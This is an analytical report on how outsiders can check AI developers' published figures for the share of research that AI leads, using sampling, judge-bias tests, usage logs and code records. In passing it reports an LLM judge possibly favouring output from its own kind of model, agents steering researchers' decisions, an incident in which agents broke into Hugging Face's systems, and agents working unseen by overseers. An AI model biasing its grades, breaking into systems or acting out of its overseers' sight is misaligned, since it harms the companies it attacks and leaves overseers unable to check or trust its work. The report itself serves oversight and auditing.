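A developer can use reclassification to misstate the share without inventing data. Reclassification means raising or lowering the reported share by changing labels, levels or boundaries while the work stays the same. The table shows the team from the example week at a later point. AI now leads 110 of its 200 hours, or 55 percent, which is above the 50 percent threshold.

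| Form | What the developer does | New share | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling led work as assisted | Regrades 12 led hours to AL3 because a person signs off | 49% | Grades fall, but agents still work just as long without instructions |
| Merging tasks | Joins 12 led hours to 3 hours of human decisions and grades the whole as AL3 | 49% | Fewer, longer tasks for the same total hours |
| Moving work out | Assigns 24 led hours to a product team or contractor | 49% | The same code and chips under a new budget, or new invoices |
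| Enlarging the denominator | Adds 25 hours of meetings as research | 49% | More hours without more staff, all of them at AL0 |
| Changing the basket | Drops 20 led hours from the list and adds 20 human ones | 45% | The old list gives a different result |
| Choosing a quiet week | Measures while staff plan the next project and AI leads 80 of 170 hours | 47% | Neighbouring weeks show much more agent activity |
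| Letting logs lapse | Counts 14 led hours without records as human work | 48% | Billing and chip schedules show activity during the gap |

A developer can raise the share by reversing most of these steps. One trying to attract investors can count work that AI only assisted as work that AI led, leave out meetings, and measure during the busiest week of the year.

Relabelling is probably the easiest misstatement to defend, because almost every piece of work has a person's name on it. But that name doesn't justify the lower grade, since AL4 already allows for human approval. The checker should look at what happened between the first request and the finished result. If an agent worked for six hours and the only human contribution was an approval at the end, AI led the task.

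Splitting human tasks into smaller ones lowers the share only if every task counts equally. If tasks are weighted by hours, splitting has no effect as long as each piece keeps its grade, so the developer has to merge tasks instead. A checker who knows the weighting therefore knows whether to look for splitting or merging.

Work moved to a contractor is harder to trace because the contractor's records belong to another company. But if the contractor uses the developer's models, the usage appears in the developer's systems under a customer account. The checker can ask for a list of contractors that work on model development and match it against the customer accounts.

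Missing logs may be harder to correct than the other changes, because the evidence needed to reverse them may be gone. The share then depends on how gaps are counted. Treating the 14 unrecorded hours as human work gives 48 percent, while leaving them out gives 96 of 186, or 52 percent. A sensible rule would grade unrecorded work like similar work from the weeks on either side, so that a developer doesn't benefit from losing records.

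A developer can also lower its share by handing 12 hours of work back to people. That is a real change, and possibly the one that whoever set the threshold wanted. Cases between a real change and mere relabeling are harder to judge. Suppose the company makes agents stop and offer a researcher two options before they continue. People have regained some control if the researcher sometimes picks the option that the agent ranked second, or rejects both, but if every researcher always accepts the first option within seconds, the company has only relabeled the work.

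### Honest ambiguity and honest error

Many of the same changes have innocent explanations. Teams reorganise, task lists go out of date, and two careful graders will disagree about where AL3 ends. A checker who treats every change as a trick will often be wrong and will soon lose the developer's cooperation.

Timing and direction help distinguish deliberate misstatement from honest interpretation and honest mistakes. A developer that resolves an ambiguity honestly writes the rule down before it knows the result, applies it to past periods too, and accepts it when it is inconvenient. A rule is suspicious if it appears in the quarter when the share would have crossed the threshold and applies only from then on. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate the share and sometimes understate it, and they shouldn't become more common near the threshold. A developer that has made an honest mistake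 will normally correct it when shown the records.

A biased method can also produce a one-sided error without any intent to mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that drew on a survey. METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. It adds that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. If METR is right, the report understated the risk, but a weak method is enough to explain that.

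### Evidence from other thresholds

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI developer misstated an AI share. METR has judged that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much its research had sped up, but that concerns a speed-up rather than a share. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because the figures are new and outsiders have not had the records to test them. The best evidence on how companies behave near a threshold comes from tax and labour law.

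*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that lowers corporate income tax for companies that spend enough on research. Qualifying companies pay 15 percent, instead of the standard rate of 33 percent before a 2008 reform and 25 percent after it. Since the reform, small companies have had to spend at least 6 percent of their sales on research, medium ones 4 percent and large ones 3 percent. The study uses tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

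In the 2011 records, companies' reported research spending clusters just above the tax rule's thresholds. Small companies cluster only at 6 percent of sales, medium ones only at 4 and large ones only at 3, so the rule is almost certainly the cause. Chinese accounting puts research under administrative expenses, along with office equipment and business travel, so Chen and colleagues tested whether companies were relabelling other administrative expenses as research. If they were, those other expenses should fall just where reported research reaches the threshold. They do, by 0.8 percent of sales for large companies, which is about a quarter of the research spending they need to qualify. Using a model of how companies choose between investing and relabelling, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled.

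Most of the reported research was therefore genuine. Companies did the relabelling by moving real expenses between two of their own categories, where no outsider had a matching record. They had little scope to invent expenses, because the tax office held invoices from their business partners, and there is no sign that they understated sales to raise the ratio. Applicants had to pass a special audit, but Chen and colleagues say that relabelling may be hard to identify in any single audit. They also concede that some of the drop may have an innocent explanation, because companies may have started to record research that they had previously undercounted.

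An AI developer that regrades its tasks is in much the same position, since it assigns both labels itself and the work behind them is real. But the Chinese companies wanted to be above the threshold, so they more closely resemble a developer that overstates the share.

French companies offer the better parallel for understating. At 50 employees, they take on extra duties, including profit-sharing and a works council (an elected body that represents the staff). Far more companies report 49 employees on their tax returns than 50, which economists had taken as a sign that companies stop growing to avoid the duties. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated each company's headcount from payroll records, which employers must file for every worker and which are difficult to manipulate. They used the tax form's definition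 of headcount and found no spike at 49.

Errors were common at every size. Only 10 to 20 percent of companies declared exactly the number in the payroll data, and more declared too few employees than too many. The share declaring too few jumps at the threshold, from about 50 to about 70 percent. Carelessness can explain the 50 percent, since those companies had nothing to gain at this threshold, but it can't explain a jump at exactly the point where a lower number becomes useful. Understatements just large enough to reach 49 also become more common: one employee at a true size of 50, two at 51, and so on.

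The misreporting worked. The proportion of companies with a works council in the following year rose from about 25 to 60 percent where the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed at a true size of 50. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains that the legal headcount depends on the details of every labour contract. Neither employees nor outside unions could see those details, so they could not check the declared size. In practice, companies faced no penalties for a false declaration. In the model, *p* and *F* were both close to zero, so even a modest *G* was enough to make misreporting worthwhile.

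The number on the tax form became the trigger in practice because people could look it up, even though the labour code uses a different number for these duties. A published AI share could become a trigger in the same way. Even if a policy names a capability or a speed-up as its threshold, politicians and journalists may react to the share because it is the number they have.

### The bunching test with only a few developers

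Both studies rely on bunching, a pile-up of reports on the favourable side of a threshold. Chen and colleagues group companies by the ratio of research to sales and fit a smooth curve to those well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many companies would have been near the threshold without the tax cut. An excess of companies just above the threshold, matched by a gap below, shows that companies responded to the rule. Bunching alone can't separate real changes from false reports, so both studies needed a second set of numbers, administrative expenses in China and payroll records in France.

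The test needs many reports, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Suppose five of them report honestly, and each share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The chance that at least one falls between 45 and 50 percent is about 23 percent, so a single report just below a 50 percent threshold does not show that the developer misstated its share.

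A checker can instead follow each developer over time. The Chinese study also has an example of this. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies already enjoyed low taxes and showed no clear bunching. After the reform took away that privilege, the 3 percent threshold mattered to them, and they began to cluster there.

An AI developer may be understating its share if the share climbs steadily and then stalls just under the threshold while agents do more and more work. Quarterly shares of 30, 38, 45, 48, 49 and 49 percent would be suspicious if the hours that agents work without instructions grew by a fifth every quarter. If the cause is relabelling, the missing hours should reappear one level down, just as the research expenses of Chinese companies came out of a neighbouring category. Readers can see this shift if the developer publishes its hours at every level. At Anthropic, most of the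 work is already at "collaborates", the level just below "leads". Claude led 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, so at least 64 percent was at "collaborates", and a small shift in the border between the two levels would move the share by many points.

The reported share can also stall for legitimate reasons. AI may have taken over the easy tasks first, or the developer may have put people back in charge of some work. IT之家 notes that Anthropic's figures would be expected to change if developers coordinated a slowdown. To check whether the developer's grading standard has changed instead, the checker can draw tasks from before and after the stall, remove the dates, and have independent graders apply one set of rules to all of them. If these graders score the later tasks higher than the developer did, but not the earlier ones, the developer's standard has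 shifted.

This comparison requires records from a time when the developer had no reason to report a low share. Most developers have no such reason now, so they should preserve their current task records and grades even if nobody plans to check them yet.

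## Recomputing Anthropic's published figure of 26 percent

Anthropic's 26 percent, which comes from its R&D Automation Index, is the best figure to practise recomputing because the company published its method along with the result. It did so partly to let other leading developers measure themselves the same way, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). IT之家 reports that the company still regards its measures as prototypes and says that comparing developers would require a common method and independent verification.

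*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a summary for Korean programmers, reports that outside experts looked for faults in the proposal at a workshop. But criticising a method is different from regrading the tasks. The closest thing to an outside check since then is METR's November 2026 assessment, which estimated a speed-up.

### How Anthropic arrived at the figure

Anthropic built the index in six steps:

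1. **Sampling staff.** For each week of July 2026, it drew a sample of 20 percent of the staff in the relevant departments.
2. **Listing tasks.** A Claude agent read each sampled person's week from internal documents and from Slack, the company's chat system, and listed the tasks it found. This gave about 15,000 tasks.
3. **Sorting them.** Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories and froze these as the task basket.
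4. **Investigating.** Claude looked into how the company carried out these tasks and how much of the work AI did.
5. **Grading.** A second Claude model, the judge, assigned the automation levels.
6. **Adding up.** In August 2026, 26 percent of the measured work was at AL4, the level Anthropic labels "leads".

To repeat the last step, the checker needs the list of categories and each category's weight, grade and tasks. To repeat the earlier steps, the checker also needs the original messages and documents, and the instructions Anthropic gave the models.

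The checker should test the second step separately, because any task the agent overlooked is missing from all the later steps. The checker can pick 20 of the sampled weeks at random, have a person read the same messages, and compare that person's list of tasks with the agent's. Suppose the person finds 15 tasks in a week where the agent found 12. If the three missing tasks are mostly decisions that a researcher announced in one line, the agent is overlooking human work and the published share is too high, but if they are mostly jobs that an agent finished overnight, the share is too low.

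### The weights and the earlier months

IT之家 gives the number of categories but not their weights. It lists 542 nodes at several levels of a tree, of which only 378 are the finest categories, so the other 164 must be broader headings. If "data preparation" and its subcategory "removing duplicate documents" both counted towards the share, the same work would be counted twice. The checker should therefore ask which nodes have weights.

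The choice of weights could change the figure far more. Suppose the judge puts 98 of the 378 finest categories at AL4. With equal weights, the share is 26 percent. The 15,000 tasks average about 40 per category, but some categories will be much larger than others. If the 98 categories average only 20 tasks each, they contain 1,960 tasks, and the share by number of tasks is 13 percent. If they average 80 tasks each, the share is 52 percent. The same grades can therefore put the share above or below a threshold of 50 percent, depending on the weights. Weighting by human-equivalent hours would give another result.

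If the judge graded whole categories instead of single tasks, the index could jump suddenly even if the work changed gradually. This may explain part of the rise from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The checker can test this by grading single tasks from both months.

The February figure is also difficult to recompute because Anthropic drew up the basket in July. To apply it to February, somebody has to work out how staff did each kind of task five months earlier. The best evidence is the messages and documents from February, graded in the same way as the later ones. A judge that works from July's descriptions and a general idea of what older models could do is guessing, and the expectation that older models were weaker may well make the guess too low.

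A basket from the end of a period also tends to exaggerate the rise. Companies do more of the work that AI has made easier, so a July basket will contain a lot of the work that AI does well. Suppose experiment code made up 20 percent of the research in February and 40 percent in July, and that by August AI leads 65 percent of that code and none of the other research. The July basket gives an AI share of 0.40 × 65, or 26 percent. The February basket gives 0.20 × 65, or 13 percent. Both would give a share near zero for February, so the apparent growth is about twice as large with the July basket. Anthropic could show how much the choice of basket affects its figure by also publishing the August share under a February basket.

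### Three headlines from one dataset

| Lowest level that counts | AI share, August 2026 | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Over 90% | At least 40 points over |
| AL4, "leads" | 26% | 24 points under |
| AL5, fully autonomous | 0% | 50 points under |

Journalists have reported these numbers differently. Reuters wrote that Claude "now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models". A month later, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) included the zero share of fully autonomous work in its headline and reported the figures alongside the views of the investor Ben Horowitz. He named four conditions, including faster training and lower computing needs, for a cycle in which models keep building better successors, and said that none had been met. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic's index describes Claude's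 role in the work. The index does not compare Claude's performance with that of human researchers, so a high share is compatible with poor research.

Of the three cut-offs, only AL4 gives a figure that can still move much in both directions. The share at or above AL3 is already close to its ceiling, and the share at AL5 cannot fall. But about 64 percent of the work is at AL3 itself, so the AL4 figure depends heavily on how the judge separates AL3 from AL4, and its reliability on that distinction matters more than its overall reliability.

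### What the agreement rates show

Anthropic compared the judge's grades with those of its own employees. The judge and an employee gave the same grade 59 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 percent of the time. Two employees grading the same work gave the same grade only 35 percent of the time.

The 97 percent is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it appears, because it counts ratings that are off by one level. A judge that rated every task AL3 without reading it would be within one level of every task at AL2, AL3 or AL4. Nearly all of Anthropic's work is at those levels, so that judge would also score very high. A one-level error can move a task across the boundary that determines the 26 percent.

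The 59 percent also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If the remaining tenth of the work in the published results is at AL2, two graders who assigned levels at random in these proportions would choose the same level 0.64² + 0.26² + 0.10² of the time, or about 49 percent. A rate of 59 percent is only a fifth of the way from 49 percent to perfect agreement. This comparison is probably too harsh, because the employees clearly spread their grades more widely. If they had used the same proportions, they would have matched each other about 49 percent of the time by chance, but they matched only 35 percent of the time. Wider spreads make chance matches rarer, so the judge's 59 percent is further above chance than this comparison suggests. The checker needs the full table of the judge's levels against the employees' to calculate how much further.

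The judge agreed with employees more often (59 percent) than they agreed with each other (35 percent). One possible explanation, favorable to Claude, is that every task has a correct grade and two graders match only when both find it. Employees who match each other 35 percent of the time would then each be right about 59 percent of the time, since 0.59 × 0.59 is about 0.35. A judge that matches them 59 percent of the time would be right almost always. On this reading, people are inconsistent, and Claude applies the scale as the average person would without those inconsistencies.

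The other explanation is that the judge and the employees make the same mistakes. The judge relied partly on what employees wrote about their own work. If an engineer tells colleagues "I fixed the data loader" when an agent did so from a one-line request, the engineer and the judge may agree on a grade that is too low. Employees would also match the judge more often if they saw its grade first, and the effect could be large. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. 86 percent of the time, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

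That trial also gives reason for caution about the levels. At AL3 a person makes the decisions, and each analyst in the trial formally did so. If researchers at Anthropic accept an agent's preferred option as readily as those analysts did, the agent may in effect have made the decisions in some of the work rated "collaborates". A grader could not detect this from a message in which the researcher announces the choice.

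Employees' grades are an imperfect standard for comparison. Two trained people who agree on only a third of their grades either are using a vague scale or know different things about the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey partly for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A checker should ask how many employees graded tasks, how Anthropic chose them, and whether they graded their own tasks or other people's.

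### Why a lean matters more than random error

A judge's mistakes partly cancel in the total if it sometimes grades too high and sometimes too low, but they accumulate if it errs more in one direction. Suppose the true shares are 26 percent at AL4 and 64 percent at AL3.

| The judge's errors at the border | Reported share |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| It grades a tenth of the AL4 work as AL3, and nothing moves the other way | 23.4% |
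| It grades a tenth of the AL4 work as AL3, and an equal amount of AL3 work as AL4 | 26.0% |
| It grades a tenth of the AL4 work as AL3, and a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4 | 29.8% |

In the last row, the judge misclassifies AL3 and AL4 work at the same rate, and the share rises by almost four points. There is far more work at AL3 than at AL4, so the judge wrongly moves more work up (6.4 points) than down (2.6 points). The errors cancel only if the judge misclassifies equal amounts of work in each direction. A checker can also run this calculation backwards. If the judge makes both errors at a rate of one in ten and reports 26 percent, the true share is about 21 percent.

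None of these errors shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 15,000 independent tasks, the margin of sampling error would be about ±0.7 points. One person's tasks resemble each other, so the real margin is larger. With 15 tasks per person-week and a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, it would be about ±1.4 points. That is still smaller than the 2.6 points in the second row of the table, which would not shrink even if Anthropic sampled every employee for a year.

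The error from a judge's lean also grows with the true share. The judge in the second row understates Claude's share by 2.6 points when the true share is 26 percent. When the true share is 55 percent, the same lean understates it by 5.5 points, giving a reported figure of 49.5 percent, just under a threshold of 50. Anthropic's published agreement rates can't rule out such a lean, because they don't show the direction of the mismatches. The checker should ask how often employees put a task at AL4 when the judge put it at AL3, and how often the reverse happened.

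### A model that grades its own kind

Claude does much of the work, describes how the work was done, and then grades it. Anthropic concedes that this is a weakness, but it is hard to avoid because nobody could afford to pay people to read every week of messages from hundreds of employees.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing AI judges lists several known biases of large language models (LLMs). They favour longer answers, react to the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and may score the output of related models more highly. Those findings concern judges of quality, whereas Anthropic's judge decides who led the work, so they don't establish the size or even the direction of its bias. Claude might get too much credit because agents leave long, orderly accounts of what they did, while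 a researcher's contribution may be one line in a chat. It might also get too little, because agents usually present their work as carrying out the user's wishes, and a judge could mistake a vague request for close direction.

The checker can test for these biases by changing the evidence and grading it again:

- Shorten the agent's account to the length of the person's, and see whether the grade falls.
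- List the levels from AL5 down to AL0 instead of upwards.
- Remove the names, call the two parties "worker A" and "worker B", and ask whether B completed most of the task from a general request by A. If the answer changes when the judge learns that B is Claude, the judge is biased.
- Ask only whether the task meets the standard for AL4, without showing the rest of the scale.

The last test follows from a finding about judge models. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge can detect that an answer breaks a rule when it checks that rule alone, but find no violation when it checks the same answer against a longer list that includes the rule. In almost every inconsistent case, the judge was more lenient with the longer list, and inconsistency increased with the length of the list for every model tested.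 Asking the judge to reason in structured steps did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. The effect may be small here, because the list has only six levels and a level is not a prohibition, but it would be a bias that a large sample does not remove.

Running the judge several times and taking a vote would look more reliable than it is. Judges whose outputs are highly correlated deserve less weight, as Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, argues. A standard formula shows how much less. If the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the panel is worth

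*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Five copies of Claude whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2.

A model from another company should share fewer of Claude's blind spots, and 박정환 lists validation by such a model, or by a third party, among the requirements for outside verification. There is little direct evidence for this remedy. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) examines a software developer's personal log of 51 code changes that Claude had approved and a second model then reviewed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is one person's record, and finding bugs is a different skill from grading automation. We also can't tell how many of the 29 bugs Claude would have found on a second look. Anthropic would also be reluctant to show its research messages to a competitor's model, but it could instead run an open-weight model, one that anybody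 can download, on its own machines.

Replacing the judge with a newer Claude can change the grading standard between reports. Anthropic should therefore keep the old judge and have both models grade the same period. Any difference between their shares for that period comes from the change of judge and should not count as a change in the research.

### Re-rating a sample blind

The most convincing check is to have people grade a random sample of the same tasks. Anthropic first provides the complete list of tasks, and the checker then draws the sample, so the company cannot prepare the sampled records in advance. Two people grade each task independently, without seeing the judge's grade or the date. They work from the original messages, documents and agent transcripts, because a summary written by Claude would pass on any bias in Claude's reading of them. A third person settles any disagreement.

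Before starting, the graders need a written rule for telling AL3 from AL4, and practice applying it. If they agree as rarely as Anthropic's employees did, their results will be no better than the judge's. They should grade a batch of perhaps 50 practice tasks, discuss the disagreements, clarify the rule, and repeat with a new batch until they mostly agree on which borderline tasks are AL3 and which are AL4.

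The number of tasks depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a share *p* and a margin of *E* either way at 95 percent confidence, the sample size is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

With *p* = 0.26 and *E* = 0.05, the required sample is 296 tasks. If the judge graded whole categories and the categories have equal weight, the checker can sample categories instead. Because there are few categories, a sample covers a large share of them, which reduces the number needed from *n* to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*), where *N* is the number of categories.

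| Margin | Single tasks | From 542 categories | From 378 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 296 | 192 | 167 |
| 3 points | 822 | 327 | 260 |
| 2 points | 1,848 | 420 | 314 |

Sampling categories saves less grading work than the table suggests, because a grader has to read several tasks to grade one category fairly, and unequal weights increase the sample size needed. Near a threshold of 50 percent, a margin of error of 5 points requires sampling 385 individual tasks.

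People can grade the smallest of these samples. Two graders who both spend half an hour on each of its 296 tasks need 296 hours in total, or less than four weeks each. Reading everything would mean relying on AI again, which is expensive and uncertain. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them, and was left unsure whether those models had reported accurately.

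A margin of error of 5 points is small enough to reveal a large error. If the graders put 40 percent of the sample at AL4, the published 26 percent is wrong. But it would not reveal a shift from 26 to 23.4 percent, because that difference is only 2.6 points.

The checker can do better with the same 296 tasks by comparing the two grades of each task instead of calculating a new share. A task counts as +1 if the graders move it up to AL4, −1 if they move it down from AL4, and 0 otherwise. The average is the judge's lean. If the only errors are the 2.6 percent of tasks that the judge put too low, the margin on this average is about 1.8 points, so the checker can detect the lean. If a tenth of all tasks cross the AL4 border in either direction, the margin is about 3.6 points, and the checker needs about 565 tasks to detect a lean of 2.6 points. A sensible plan is to grade 300 tasks, see how many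 cross the border, and then decide how many more to grade.

### What re-rating cannot catch

Re-rating checks only the grades of tasks on Anthropic's list, so it misses work that left no trace in Slack or internal documents. Some of that work is human, such as thinking, talking in corridors and making decisions in meetings where nobody takes notes. Leaving out this human work makes the AI share too high.

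Agents also do unrecorded work, possibly a great deal of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by 6 to 1. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People can't describe work they haven't read, so a list based on their messages will miss some of the agents' work. 박정환 adds that about 30,000 agents were active at once on just one of Anthropic's internal platforms.

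The finding that nothing reached AL5 is somewhat doubtful because Anthropic's method starts from a person's week, while work at AL5 has little or no human involvement. For example, an agent that watches a training run every night and repairs it without telling anyone would not appear in anyone's messages. The true figure could still be zero, but a survey of people's weeks is a poor way to measure it.

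Suppose a fifth of the research left no trace. If people did all of that fifth, the AI-led share of the whole is 0.8 × 26, or 20.8 percent. If AI led all of it, the share is 20.8 + 20, or 40.8 percent. Re-rating the recorded work would confirm the 26 percent in both cases.

A badly drawn basket would also go undetected. If the chosen departments exclude a team whose work is mostly done by people, or if July was an unusual month, the graders will reproduce a share of the wrong total. To test the basket, the checker can take a few dozen employees from just outside the chosen departments, list their tasks for a week, and count how many of those tasks belong to model development. The checker can then list tasks inside the chosen departments in a later month to see how quickly the basket is going out of date. If 2 percent of October's tasks fit none of the 542 categories, the basket still describes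 the work, but if 20 percent don't fit, it needs replacing.

A reader of the Redwood Research blog, which is run by an AI safety organisation, made a more basic objection, that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure because it ignores how AI changes the work a company does. The objection is strongest against a frozen basket, which leaves out any extra experiments that agents have made practical. The checker can find these only in records that don't depend on an employee mentioning the work, such as the usage logs.

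## Testing the share against usage logs and code records

Usage logs record work that goes through a model, and a code repository records each change to the software, along with who wrote it, when, and who approved it. Neither records much of the work people do without a model, so the checker also needs a record of how people spend their time.

### What a log entry can test

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a data filter is dropping good documents. The agent works for three hours, reading files, running tests and launching two subagents (helper agents). The engineer corrects it once, then merges the fix. A good log records each of these details in a separate field.

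| Field | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the session | Whether the work is research, and whether it ran without a person | A nightly job may carry the name of the engineer who set it up |
| Model and version | Whether a jump in the share coincides with a new model | Staff may use several models on one task |
| Tokens | Which kinds of work agents take part in | A wordy model uses more tokens for the same result |
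| Tools called | Whether the agent did the work or only answered questions | Many calls fail or repeat earlier ones |
| Run time | How long the agent worked between instructions | The agent may be waiting for another program |
| Human interventions | The border between AL3 and AL4 | "Carry on" and "use another method" both count as one |
| Outcome | Whether the team used the work | Somebody, often another model, has to judge success |

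Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems leave far more extensive records than people do. These records make agents' work easier to audit, but to a checker who reads only the logs, AI will appear to do nearly everything at the company.

### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI published figures from its logs in September 2026. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates outside customers pay to run the models from their own software, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

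OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It says the figures cover most agent use but miss some because the tools change so fast.

The figures soon went out of date. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that median use had reached $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile $23,000. This fits the trend in dollar figures that Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

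Average run time rose by about 84 percent between the two reports, while median spending at API prices quadrupled. The gap may partly reflect the comparison of an average with a median, but spending also rises when staff switch to a more expensive model, which OpenAI lists as a possible cause. Spending at API prices is therefore an unreliable measure of how much work agents did.

### Why 3.1 to 1 does not mean 76 percent

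Agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76 percent. AI would be doing 76 percent of the research only if an hour of run time produced as much useful work as an hour of a person's time. Let *q* be the human-equivalent hours of work that the team actually uses from each hour of run time. If people spend all their own hours on research that they lead, then

AI share = 3.1*q* / (3.1*q* + 1)

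| Useful human-equivalent hours per hour of run time (*q*) | AI share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 90% |

The same log is therefore compatible with almost any share, and *q* varies widely between tasks. When Claude spent two hours on a crash that would have taken a person two to three days, *q* was between 8 and 12. If a researcher throws the result away, *q* is zero. If three agents attempt the same fix and the team keeps one attempt, the other two add only run time.

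Time that agents spend waiting may also inflate the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the ratio at 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, which is possible only because many agents run at once. An agent that starts an eight-hour training job and waits for it may add a full workday to the total. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, and the checker should ask whether it also includes them in run time. If so, an agent that hands its work to ten subagents and waits adds eleven agent-hours in one hour.

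The human side of the ratio also needs a correction, because people spend part of the day directing and checking agents, and that time belongs to the tasks AI led. If it takes up 30 percent of the day, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.7, and at a *q* of 0.1 the share rises from 24 to 31 percent.

To estimate *q*, the checker can sample sessions, find out which results the team used, and have people estimate how long each result would have taken by hand. Run time is still useful for detecting changes. If it doubles while the reported share stays the same, either *q* has fallen or the developer has changed how it grades.

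### Tokens, interventions and success rates

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by research phase, using Epoch AI's task list. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of tokens.

Usage logs show where agents produce text, which is not the same as where they lead. An agent that watches a training run may write thousands of tokens an hour, while a recommendation to cancel the run takes one sentence. If only a small fraction of the text is for planning, that is therefore weak evidence that people do the planning. The fraction is more useful for testing a developer's claim that AI leads its planning, because the developer should be able to point to the sessions.

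Growth in token use is no better a guide to the share. The median OpenAI researcher's token use in June 2026 was 56 times its level the previous November, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. A share can't grow 56-fold unless it starts below 2 percent. The legal department's use also rose 13-fold.

A category of token use in the logs is more convincing evidence when a record outside the logs changes with it. As agents gave more technical help, posts fell in one of the main channels where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for support, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. So agents probably replaced some of the help that colleagues used to give each other.

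Interventions are the most direct evidence of the automation level. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so fewer than half could have been at AL5. Counting interventions can't distinguish AL3 from AL4, because a supervisor also corrects the agent at AL4, so a grader has to read them. An agent told "The test data is in the other folder" is still leading the work, but a series of instructions about what to compute next means the person is leading it.

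OpenAI's later figures count tasks that agents finished without intervention. EconoTimes reports that agents finished 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks this way in October, up from 13 percent in March, and 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 percent. Success rates between August and mid-October ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

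These rates also leave out the work researchers kept for themselves. If researchers delegate 40 percent of their four-to-eight-hour tasks and agents finish 35 percent of those unaided, agents complete 14 percent of all such tasks unaided. In its September report, OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are unclear, the success rate is 67 percent without the unclear tasks, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

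### Who wrote the code

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from the low single digits, before the company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, to more than 80 percent by May 2026. A coding agent can add a line naming itself as co-author in Git, the software most teams use to store code. Chan and colleagues point to a standard that Cursor, which makes a code editor, has proposed for labelling AI-written code. If the code has no labels, the checker can compare the text of a merged change with what agents wrote in their sessions.

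Authorship labels can understate or overstate the AI's share. An engineer who copies an agent's code into a file and commits it is recorded as its author. `git blame` attributes each line to whoever last changed it, so an agent that tidies the spacing in an old file can be listed as the author of code that a person wrote years ago. If a team combines 20 small changes into one before merging, a single co-author label may cover all 20.

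Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines in a week and labels 8,000 of them as AI-written. A checker finds that 1,500 of the 8,000 come from renaming a variable throughout the code and excludes them. Another 500 are human code that an agent moved to a new file, so the checker counts them as human-written. These corrections reduce AI's share from 80 percent to 6,000 of 8,500 lines, or 71 percent. But 700 lines credited to people match the text of agent sessions. Counting those as AI-written raises the share to 79 percent, close to the original figure only because the labeling errors nearly canceled out.

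The approval field needs the same care. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. If a repository doesn't distinguish human approvals from model approvals, a change that no person examined may be mistaken for supervised work and rated AL4 instead of AL5.

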